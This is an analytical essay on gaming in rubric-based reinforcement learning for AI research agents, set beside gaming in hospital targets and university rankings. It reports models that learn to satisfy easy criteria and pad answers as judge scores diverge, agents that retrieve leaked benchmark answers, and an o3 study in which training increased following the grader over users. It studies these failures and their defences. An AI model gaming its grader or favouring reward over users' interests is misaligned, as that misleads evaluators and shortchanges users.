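Here *W*<sub>k</sub> is the combined weight of the criteria in group *k*. For each criterion, *q* is 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not, so a single failure makes the whole product zero. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the reward for raising one probability becomes

$$\frac{\partial E[S]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

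where the product covers the other criteria in the same group. Imagine three equally weighted criteria that share 30 of a rubric's 100 points. If the two companions of a criterion each hold with probability 0.9, meeting it earns 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of the group's weight, which is 24.3 points on average. If each companion holds with probability 0.2, it earns only 0.04 of the weight, or 1.2 points. Under a plain sum, the same criterion would earn 10 points in both cases. Grouping therefore makes an isolated easy item nearly worthless and raises the value of the last missing piece.

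The edited answers confirmed this. When the researchers grouped the original criteria without rewording them, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 instead of raising it by 7.3. With ProRubric's failure clauses, the needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
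| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping alone recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a larger, 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. But ProRubric still left the small model 17 points below its score before training. Part of this gap comes from covering more of the listed requirements, most of which the untrained model's short, cautious answers missed. Judges without a rubric disagreed on whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's.

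Part of the problem remains because the points for separate groups are still added together. One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the question's 32 criteria into four groups, worth 59 points for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that never sends the patient to hospital could still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75 percent. An answer that does send the patient to hospital but omits the advice not to eat or drink also loses all 59 emergency points, so a minor omission is penalized as heavily as a dangerous one.

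Strict all-or-nothing scoring may not be necessary. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well, and so did asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. In all the successful methods, no criterion earns points by itself.

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline on criteria missing from the rubric, and the new results also partly support that explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave it as much weight as an average group. Appropriateness under the plain sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping, and under ProRubric it rose to 43.1. This gain is less surprising than one from grouping alone, because the added criterion closely resembles the physicians' test.

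Grouping also doesn't account for which criteria depend on others. An answer might recommend the wrong drug and still earn points for explaining that drug's side effects well. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a dependency graph for each question, so that failing one criterion reduces the credit for those that depend on it. This is more precise than grouping, but a person or model has to map the dependencies correctly.

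### Where the plain sum did well

The researchers repeated the comparison in other subjects, using four general questions about appropriateness, such as whether an answer avoids repetition. The figures for medicine therefore differ from those above.

| Subject | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
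| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training on the plain sum greatly improved writing. Judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model, in at least 98 percent of the pairs where they picked a winner. The study does not explain this improvement. Naming an item earned little under the writing rubrics (1.3 points, versus 7.3 in medicine), but adding unrequested material earned almost as much as it did in medicine.

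Science criteria often require a derivation, so a model cannot satisfy them just by mentioning a term. It can still earn points for correct material that nobody asked for, and this made the trained model's answers less focused. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the extra completeness worth the length and preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. The other, GPT-5.6-luna, usually preferred the untrained model.

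Readers sometimes want broad coverage. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, training on a weighted sum raised the score from 51.8 to 62.9, compared with 61.1 for ProRubric. ProRubric's answers tended to summarize the main methods in a field and leave out rare ones. A sum may therefore work better when a user asks for every known treatment, while groups may work better when the user asks which treatment to choose.

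### One failure that cancels the rest

A veto is stricter than a group because it also cancels points earned elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) calculates a weighted sum, then sets it to zero if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or below 1 on two of them. A model can't make up for missing an emergency with advice about diet, but an answer that fails one essential criterion also earns nothing for improvements anywhere else.

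Vetoes magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer scores zero if it fails any of ten essential criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 5 percent of good answers on each criterion, independently. Then about 40 percent of perfect answers score zero (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Under a weighted sum, a perfect answer would lose 5 percent of the points for those criteria on average.

Strict rules can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If every answer to a question scores zero, the training algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another. When the ProRubric researchers put all the criteria into a single group, all eight answers in a batch received the same reward about two thirds of the time. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was slightly lower.

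Medicare recently added a veto to its hospital star ratings. Safety makes up 22 percent of the weighted score, so a hospital in the worst quarter for safety could still earn five stars by doing well on everything else. Since 2026, such a hospital can receive at most four stars, and from 2027 it will lose one star, according to *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a presentation by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The cap affected only 15 of the 3,203 rated hospitals in its first year. It applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, and 844 of the rated hospitals have fewer. Most hospitals cannot choose which measures Medicare collects, so this gap is hard to exploit deliberately, but a small hospital can earn five stars with little evidence that it is safe.

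England's National Health Service (NHS) treats a deficit as a veto on a good rating. Under the *NHS Oversight Framework 2025/26*, the agency NHS England averages the scores of each hospital trust or other local trust, then sorts trusts into four segments, with 1 the best. A trust with an underlying deficit cannot be placed in a segment better than 3. *NHS league tables*, published by NHS Providers, the association that represents trusts, objects that this rule marked down some well-run trusts that had accepted harder financial targets to help balance their region's budget. A trust that wants a good rating now has a reason to refuse such targets, even if refusing leaves patients in the region worse off.

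### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, discharge or transfer a set share of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, 98 percent at first and 95 percent since 2010. The target has two pass marks, four hours for each patient and 95 percent for the hospital. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95 percent mark in any week paid a fine of about $300 for every late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. A hospital with 1,000 patients in a week would pay nothing if 50 were late and $15,300 if 51 were.

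*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes computer screens in NHS emergency departments that changed color as patients approached the four-hour limit. In 2011–13, more than 10 percent of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' summary of the research. The paper estimates what waiting times would have been without the limit by drawing a smooth curve through the times on either side of this spike, and concludes that the target increased admissions by about 12 percent. Many of the extra patients received little treatment on the ward, which suggests that doctors admitted them mainly to meet the target.

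But the target also cut the waits of affected patients by an average of 21 minutes, and Gruber and colleagues estimate that it reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 percent. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most. They did not fall further when empty beds made extra admissions easier, so shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, probably saved these lives. The reduction was largest for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where speed matters, and absent for several cancers. The study had no comparison hospitals and no records of waits from before the target. Gruber and colleagues also assume that the patients staff hurried through were otherwise like the rest, which the patients' recorded characteristics support.

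The spike is therefore a sign of distorted decisions, but it doesn't prove that the target did more harm than good. Deaths, which the target did not measure, fell.

A pass mark such as the four-hour target still gives a hospital no reason to hurry for a patient who has already waited longer than that. Some hospitals also kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the limit, as Bevan and Hamblin report. NHS England later proposed measuring the average wait instead, hoping to smooth out the spike and draw attention to very long waits, according to The King's Fund, a health research charity. Every minute counts equally in an average, so cutting a wait from twelve hours to eleven improves it as much as cutting one from four to three. But because an average is a kind of sum, a hospital could also improve it by hurrying patients with minor injuries, who are easier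 to treat quickly.

The NHS last met the 95 percent target nationally in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from AE* (2026) reports 74.9 percent for 2025–26 and an interim goal of 85 percent by 2028–29. The estimated benefits date from years when most hospitals were close to the target, and may be smaller now.

### Key targets in the NHS star ratings

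The star ratings that England gave its hospitals from 2001 to 2005 combined thresholds with a broader score. A few key targets, mostly about waiting times, counted separately from a larger "balanced scorecard" of other measures. A hospital trust that did badly on the key targets could not make up for it on the scorecard.

In the last year of the ratings, an ambulance trust received two penalty points for narrowly missing a key target and six for missing it badly. Four points meant one star, and six or more meant none. For the eight-minute response target, anything below 65 percent counted as a bad miss, so improving from 64 to 65 percent removed four points, while improving from 66 to 73 percent removed none.

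Managers had good reason to concentrate on the key targets. Twelve hospitals received no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Long waits for hospital treatment then fell much faster in England than in Wales or Scotland, which did not rank their hospitals, although England also increased funding. The scorecard had less effect. Far more ambulance trusts came to meet the eight-minute key target, but the number meeting a slower standard for less urgent calls, which counted only on the scorecard, fell from 13 in 2000–01 to 11 in 2003–04.

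This is an argument for making very few rubric criteria essential. Essential criteria can prevent the worst failures, but they may also draw effort away from everything else.

### Ranks and ranges

Scores based on rank don't show how far apart competitors are. For measures with no agreed standard, the current NHS league table ranks trusts and spaces their scores evenly from 1 to 4. If every trust falls between 70 and 73 percent on such a measure, the best still scores 1 and the worst 4. NHS Providers warned of this problem in more general terms.

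In the first quarter of 2026, 48 trusts changed segment for reasons other than the deficit rule, according to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* summary. Only 18 trusts had a statistically significant change in their average score. At least 30 trusts therefore changed segment without clear evidence that their performance had changed. Anyone near a boundary has a strong incentive to gain a few hundredths of a point by whatever means is easiest.

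The National Research Council tried to avoid this in its 2010 assessment of American doctoral programs. Its committee believed that a single rank would mislead readers because the data and the weights were both uncertain, so it published ranges instead, such as 5th to 20th in a field. Each program received two ranges based on the same 20 characteristics. For one, the council asked professors how much each characteristic mattered. For the other, it asked professors to rate a sample of programs and calculated the weights that best reproduced their ratings.

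Critics complained that the results were harder to use, and a department could still advertise the better end of its more flattering range. Ranges also could not correct for poor data. Computer science departments objected that the council relied on a publication database covering few of the conferences where their field publishes. A department's range may be narrow but wrong if every count of its papers leaves out the same conferences.

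Reporting ranks as ranges would remove many of the small leads that companies advertise on AI leaderboards. The top four scores on DeepResearch Bench in April 2026 were 57.00, 56.67, 56.23 and 56.13. Suppose the per-task difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 6 points. Over 100 tasks, the average difference then has a standard error of 0.6 points and a margin of error of about 1.2. The largest gap among the four is 0.87, so each agent's rank would be "1st to 4th". A company could no longer claim a lead by submitting slightly different versions until one gained a tenth of a point.

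However, ranges could reward testing on fewer tasks. An agent tested on only 25 of the tasks would have a margin twice as wide, so a lower score could still count as a possible first place. The leaderboard would have to require every agent to be tested on the full set. It would also have to show the ranges by default. On NHS England's public dashboard, confidence intervals are optional, and readers who don't select them see a simple ordered list.

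The right range also depends on whether the leaderboard compares training methods or finished products. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the difference between ProRubric and the plain sum was −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6 points in three training runs. A ranking of the two methods needs a range that covers repeated runs, because either method could come first in a single run. A customer choosing between two finished products needs a range that covers only the variation in those products' answers and in the judge's verdicts.

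A range of this kind would not show that a model had learned to gain points by meeting easy criteria. In the medical experiment, training on the weighted sum raised coverage in every run, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points between runs. A leaderboard based on coverage would have ranked the trained model above the untrained one with some confidence, even though the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria had fallen by half.

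## Rubrics that are hidden, randomized or changed

A model trained on a fixed rubric can learn which criteria are easiest to meet, just as a college that knows the cutoff for a small class can cap its classes at 19 students. Organizers can try to prevent this by making the scoring less predictable. An exam illustrates four ways to do so.

| Design | In an exam |
|---|---|
| Secret criteria | Students don't know what earns marks. |
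| Secret test cases | Students know what earns marks but not which questions will come up. |
| Random choice of criteria | Students know all 40 items that can earn marks, and the examiner draws 20 of them for grading. |
| Revised criteria | The examiner issues a new marking scheme every year. |

### Why uncertainty can balance effort

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the targets for English hospitals and ambulance services in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). They argue that targets are easier to game when managers know exactly what the government will measure and how. In 2003, for example, the government judged emergency departments on their waiting times in a single week announced in advance. Many hospitals brought in extra staff or postponed operations for that week. Bevan and Hood suggest leaving managers uncertain about some of the details, so they have to do well all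 year.

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when such uncertainty helps. In their model, an employer wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks, but only the worker knows which task is easier. A worker who knows how much each task counts puts more effort into the easier one, while a cautious worker who knows only that either task might count more does some of both.

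A student has ten hours to study for an exam on two topics. Each hour adds 3 points on topic A or 2 points on topic B.

| Hours on A and B | Each topic counts for half | A coin toss decides which topic counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 15 points | 30 or 0 points (average 15) |
| 6 and 4 | 13 points | 18 or 8 points (average 13) |

When each topic counts for half, studying only A is the better choice for everyone. With the coin toss, studying only A still gives the higher average, but a student who dreads a zero will study both.

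Uncertainty means the employer must pay more for the same total effort, because people dislike risk. Ederer and colleagues find that uncertainty is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done together and the worker only slightly prefers one of them.

In the example, uncertainty works only because the student is cautious. Training algorithms generally push a model toward a higher average reward, so a random choice of criteria might affect a model less than it affects a person.

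### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested random choice in training. At each step, they removed a random share of each question's criteria and calculated the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here *m* is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped, *w* is its weight, and *s* is 1 if the judge finds it met. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and all 16 were scored on the same criteria so that their rewards would be comparable. The criteria were redrawn for the next step.

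On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over the others by the same proportion, which makes no difference to training, but it also adds noise. For example, two answers might each lead the rest by 6 points, one because of a single 6-point criterion and the other because of six 1-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of dropping out, both lead by 3 points on average, but the first answer's lead is always 6 or 0, while the second's is usually between 2 and 4. Noise slows learning, so dropout should hold back tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it holds back broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

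To measure gaming, they had the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model every 20 steps on questions and criteria not in the training data. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, it covers all criteria, not just new credits. Since the stronger judge can also be wrong, the researchers looked for the two scores moving in opposite directions, which a constant bias in either judge cannot cause.

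Without dropout, the stronger judge's score in medicine peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The table shows averages between steps 400 and 600 for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, stronger judge | Medicine, gap | Science, stronger judge | Science, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
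| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak to about 46 percent without dropout, and 16.4 points to about 53 percent when half the criteria were dropped. Stopping training near step 200 would have helped far more, since even the model without dropout peaked at 67.5 percent. In medicine, dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave a worse result (27.7) than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

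Rubrics often state the same requirement in several criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria share a requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped whole groups. This raised the largest model's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

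They trained almost every version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medicine. When half its criteria dropped out, it scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The paper's largest medical gain, 3 points, comes from the first run and disappears in the second. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are more convincing.

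Choosing criteria at random also can't add one that nobody wrote. If 90 percent of a rubric's weight rewards including things, a random half of its criteria will usually reward much the same behavior.

### Secret criteria

In the *Gourman Report*, Jack Gourman ranked university programs in the United States and abroad without disclosing his criteria or how he applied them. Colleges therefore had no formula to game, but they also could not learn from the ranking what to improve.

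Readers could not check it either. Critics noticed that no two schools ever tied and that the scores were separated by suspiciously regular gaps. A school's ranks for its faculty, library and administration matched its overall rank exactly, and some ranks were for departments that did not exist. These flaws were visible in the published tables, but readers could not have detected a more plausible invention. The Princeton Review still published the report commercially, and the last edition appeared in 1997.

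Leaderboard organizers could keep criteria secret during a test and publish them afterward, which would let outsiders find errors and developers learn from their results. The organizers would then need new criteria for the next round.

Some benchmarks have hidden criteria but a published method for generating them. In DRBench Pro, the agent sees only the question, while the judge also has criteria that Huang and colleagues generated from the links between Wikipedia articles. Publishing the method lets outsiders assess it, but also lets a developer generate similar criteria and train on them.

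Hiding the rubric from a model offers little protection during training, because the model gradually learns from the reward what the judge accepts. Developers can learn some of this from a leaderboard too. For example, they can submit two versions of an agent, one of which adds a summary table to every report, and see whether tables raise the score. Limiting submissions would slow this down and reduce the advantage of publishing the best of many attempts.

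A model may also learn to follow its grader's preferences in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader's preference conflicted with that of its users or developers, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

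The experiment suggests that training can make a model more likely to act on what it believes about its grader. It does not show that models can work out a secret rubric, because the models were told what the grader wanted. Much of a typical rubric is easy to guess, though, since most graders of research reports reward broad coverage, citations and caveats. The agent DuMate-DeepResearch already writes its own criteria for each question. Secrecy can therefore block tricks that depend on the exact wording of a criterion, but it is less likely to prevent general habits such as padding.

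### When an agent finds the test on the web

Secret test cases avoid the main drawback of secret criteria, because developers still know what good work should contain. *The AI Productivity Index*, a benchmark of professional work, takes this approach. Its 2025 extension enlarged a hidden set of tasks for bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors. Each task still has a request, source documents and a rubric, so developers can prepare for the kind of work without seeing the tasks.

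Secrecy is harder to maintain with research agents, because they search the web during the test and may find the questions there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of leak. A search result may point to a benchmark's files, a page may contain the question or its source but not the answer, or a page may contain both question and answer.

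They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, on six sets of medical questions. It retrieved the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions (24 percent) in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, and to fewer than 1 percent in the newer MedXpertQA. Finding the answer had a large effect on accuracy. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answers were correct 19 percent of the time when it opened a page containing the answer and 79 percent of the time one step later.

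The effect on overall scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can raise a score by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The agent scored 24.8 percent on all 149 and 20.8 percent on those for which its searches had returned no benchmark-related web address. But the questions in this smaller group may simply be harder. The researchers detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points.

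A high rate of leaks can also have little effect on the score. Google's agent opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, an American medical exam, but it answered 99 correctly with web search and 97 without. An agent from the company Valyu had no leaks on MedQA, probably because it searches a restricted set of sources such as medical journals, but its leak rate was 78 percent on a benchmark made from journal articles.

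Anthropic found a similarly small effect in its own results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection system flagged 11 answers that the multi-agent version had reached in ways the test did not intend. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. However, a detection system can miss leaks, and Anthropic had already published the higher score when it found these leaks.

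All these tests have short, definite answers, but a leaked rubric would affect a research report less visibly, for example by prompting the agent to include a fact it would otherwise have left out. The tasks and criteria of DeepResearch Bench are public, so an agent with web access could find them. In its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan says that it gave its agent only the task and used the criteria and reference reports only for grading. But the agent could search the public web throughout. This isn't evidence that it found the criteria, but a log of the pages it opened could show whether it did.

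One defense is to give agents a saved copy of the web, from which organizers can remove leaking pages. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a FutureSearch benchmark distinct from the similarly named DeepResearch Bench, has 89 tasks and a large collection of saved pages. Agents that searched only these pages performed about as well as agents on the live web. However, a saved copy becomes outdated, and organizers may be unable to restrict a commercial agent to it if the agent uses its maker's own search system.

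The other defense is to keep the tasks private. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, introduces a benchmark of office work with 91 tasks in four long projects. Models have to find what they need in emails, chat messages and company documents, then produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. The company keeps the instructions, documents and rubrics private. It has published a fifth project, which does not count toward the scores, to show developers how the tasks and grading work.

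The grade also depends on judges comparing each piece of work with another model's for quality of analysis and presentation, so a model can't do well just by guessing which facts the rubric lists. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall pass rate but met every criterion on only 3 percent of the tasks, so models had plenty of room for real improvement.

Outsiders can check the public example but have to trust the private rubrics, much as readers had to trust Gourman. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so the tasks stay secret only if the developer does not keep and study them. Despite these weaknesses, five of the nine tests in the company's overall ranking of models are now private, and they carry 60 percent of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The same page lists 14 older tests as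 "legacy", since replacing a test is another way to keep developers from adapting to it.

### New formulas at U.S. News

U.S. News made unusually large changes to its rankings in 2023. Yale Law School had stopped cooperating in November 2022, and dozens of other law schools followed. They objected that the ranking discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid.

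In its law school rankings, U.S. News cut the weight of reputation surveys from 40 to 25 percent and stopped counting spending per student. It more than doubled the weight of graduates' employment, to 33 percent, and greatly increased the weight of bar exam results. It also relied more on data that schools must report to their accreditor, the American Bar Association. Yale kept first place, tied with Stanford. Duke rose from 11th to 5th, and Columbia fell from 4th to 8th.

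U.S. News changed its college formula a few months later. It dropped class size, alumni donations and the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field, and gave more weight to how well colleges graduate students from low-income families. Vanderbilt fell from 13th to 18th and Tulane from 44th to 73rd, while more than a dozen public universities rose by 50 places or more. Columbia, which had reported wrong figures for two of the dropped measures, rose from 18th to 12th, although it no longer submitted data.

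The revisions ended some kinds of gaming, such as capping classes at 19 students, and made it harder for law schools to invent figures that their accreditor also collects. But U.S. News also began giving full credit for jobs that law schools fund for their own graduates, so a school could now raise its employment rate by funding more of them. Some of these jobs help graduates start public-interest careers, but others may only keep them out of the unemployment count for a year.

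It is therefore unclear whether gaming fell overall. The new ranks can't show this, because ranks changed mainly when the formula changed, and few colleges can have become much better or worse in a year. A fair test would track the same colleges over time on measures that neither formula uses, such as how much their students learn.

Frequent revision also has a drawback, because colleges that expect the formula to change every few years have less reason to make improvements that take a decade and more reason to look for quick gains.

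### A new judge for DeepResearch Bench

DeepResearch Bench changed its judge in May 2026 because Google planned to withdraw the old one, Gemini-2.5-Pro, not because anyone had gamed it. Du and colleagues tested three replacements on 200 reports that experts had already graded. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts most often, at 71.8 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 70.1.

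The new judge agrees with experts about as often as the old one did, but it could still rank the agents differently. Two judges that each match the experts on 71 percent of pairs could agree with each other on every pair or disagree on as many as 58 percent, depending on how many of their mistakes they share. The announcement does not compare the agents' order under the two judges. A comparison would also have to allow for missing agents, because Du and colleagues planned to regrade the agents from their original paper, but other developers had to contact them and resubmit to stay on the leaderboard.

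Changing the judge can undo gains that came from the old judge's particular mistakes. It does little else to prevent gaming, because the tasks and criteria are still public and developers can buy access to the new judge, GPT-5.5, and test their reports on it. By September, Meituan had used GPT-5.5 to grade its LongCat agent, which scored 55.25. That score is not comparable with scores from the old judge.

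### DR Tulu's changing rubric

Developers can change a rubric far more often during training than leaderboard operators can. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a small research agent with criteria that changed in response to the agent's answers.

Before training, their system searched the web for each question, and a language model used the results to write an initial set of criteria. Searching made the criteria more specific and therefore harder to satisfy with a vague remark. After a search, 56 percent of the criteria stated a definite fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22 percent when a model wrote them from memory.

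At each training step, the agent researched a question several times and wrote several answers. GPT-4.1 read the answers, the material the agent had found and the existing criteria, then wrote new criteria for differences between the answers that the old criteria missed. Some new criteria rewarded strengths, such as a relevant fact that appeared in only one answer, and others penalized faults or tricks. For instance, an agent can improve its citation score by copying sources word for word, because a copied sentence always matches its source. Once copying appears in some answers, the system can add a criterion that penalizes it.

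A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then graded every answer. The system removed any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same, since it could not separate good answers from bad. It ranked the remaining new criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and kept only those at the top. With four answers, a criterion that two of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, one that three meet has 0.43, and one that all four meet has 0. The initial criteria stayed in the rubric throughout.

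In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey article. Some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The changing rubric gained a penalty for irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained it as training continued. A second model, trained with one fixed criterion, received no such penalty.

The full agent started from Qwen3-8B, which was first trained to imitate GPT-5's research sessions. Training on rubrics then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

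| Benchmark | Before rubric training | After |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 45.4 |

Most of this gain does not seem to come from changing the rubric. A version trained with only the initial criteria averaged at most 2 points lower over three of the benchmarks. The difference grew during training, so it might matter more in longer runs. In a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics, criteria based on a search led to an average of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written from memory and 54.8 for one general instruction used on every question. The method doesn't depend on a stronger model. After 1,000 steps, the agent had gained 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B wrote the criteria and judged the answers, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models did.

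These comparisons show how well the agent scored but not how much it gamed the rubrics. The four benchmarks also use rubrics, so they may reward some of the same habits as training did. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards did not always do best on the benchmarks, and they suspect that some had adapted to the training judge's preferences. A better test would be to have experts compare reports from agents trained on changing and fixed rubrics, without seeing either rubric.

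The system can penalize a trick only after it appears, and only if GPT-4.1 recognizes it as one. It works best when some answers use the trick and others don't. If every answer is padded, GPT-4.1 has no concise answer to compare them with. Any criterion it writes against padding then gives all the answers the same score, and the system deletes that criterion.

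## Does the comparison with universities and hospitals hold?

Training experiments show how models respond to rubrics, but not what companies will do with the products they sell. The forecast that those products will go the way of colleges and hospitals rests on four premises:

1. Published scores change how an organization works, not only how it presents itself.
2. Companies that build research agents are under comparable pressure to score well.
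3. Rubrics for reports leave out as much as ranking formulas do.
4. Gaming is cheaper for an AI developer than for a dean or a hospital director.

If all four are true, developers should game rubrics at least as much as colleges and hospitals gamed their measures, and sooner.

### Inside ranked law schools

The main evidence that rankings change an organization from within comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how American law schools responded to the U.S. News rankings. Their book draws on more than 200 anonymous interviews with admissions officers, deans and others, according to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Early in the project, they held 140 long interviews with administrators, professors and staff, and brief interviews with 93 prospective students. They also read the schools' websites and advertising.

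Espeland and Sauder describe four mechanisms. A ranking combines unlike things, such as a library and a bar exam pass rate, into one number, so people begin to treat a gap of a few places as a real difference. It also helps to create the order it reports, because strong applicants choose the higher-ranked school and raise its average test score for the next edition. Administrators study the formula to find figures they can change. Finally, stories circulate about deans who lost their jobs after their schools fell in the ranking, so other deans act before their own schools slip.

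Law schools focused most on test scores because they saw them as the fastest way to raise their rank. The ranking began to influence who could study law and what they paid. Many schools shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some placed applicants with low scores in part-time programs, whose students U.S. News left out of the average score until 2009.

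However, interviews can't show what the schools would have done without a ranking. Competition for students might have led them to make the same changes, and a dean may blame U.S. News for an unpopular decision. There were no unranked schools for comparison, because U.S. News ranks every accredited law school. Hibbard's experiment with Wisconsin hospitals partly fills this gap because it had comparison groups.

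Only some of the four mechanisms carry over to research agents. Reverse-engineering the formula is easier when the criteria and grading code are public. But the self-reinforcing effect is mostly missing. The files that developers submit to DeepResearch Bench contain the questions and the agent's reports, so the judge can't take the agent's reputation into account, and a high rank doesn't raise the agent's later scores.

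### Pressure on AI companies

Companies value a high benchmark ranking enough to advertise it. In *How NVIDIA AI-Q Reached #1 on DeepResearch Bench I and II*, Biswas, Jain and colleagues (2026) announced that NVIDIA's research agent led both versions of the benchmark. Their post ends with a list of sessions at NVIDIA's conference the following week, including one on "evaluation-driven development".

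The search company Octen (2026) announced in a press release that it had come third. The release gives Octen's overall score on DeepResearch Bench as 55.58, but the margins it lists over Google, OpenAI, Grok and Perplexity match those products' scores on DeepResearch Bench II to the hundredth of a point. Octen's agent scored 56.31 on the original benchmark. Someone who read only the release could not tell which benchmark the score came from.

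In August 2026, Baidu, the Chinese search company behind DuMate, launched its own leaderboard. It has more than 200 office tasks, according to TechNode's *Baidu launches DuMateBench benchmark for real world AI agent delivery* (2026).

The value of a high place is much less clear. Neither NVIDIA nor Octen reports gaining customers, revenue or investment from its rank. The evidence for universities is stronger, since Temple's business school gained students and tuition income as it rose in the rankings.

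The best-known companies may not be competing for first place. In *DuMate-DeepResearch* (2026), Yan and colleagues rank 27 systems by their scores on DeepResearch Bench. Google's agent is 24th and OpenAI's is 25th, based on the benchmark organizers' tests of 2025 versions. ChatGPT is still far better known than any of the agents ranked above OpenAI's. The pressure to score well therefore seems strongest on lesser-known companies, for whom a leaderboard is an easy way to get noticed. OpenAI and Google have other reasons to care about scores, including the benchmarks they publish themselves.

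### What the rubrics leave out

The claim that rubrics omit as much as ranking formulas is the weakest of the four. U.S. News ranks universities without assessing any lectures or essays, while DeepResearch Bench II has dozens of criteria for each question and a judge that reads the whole report.

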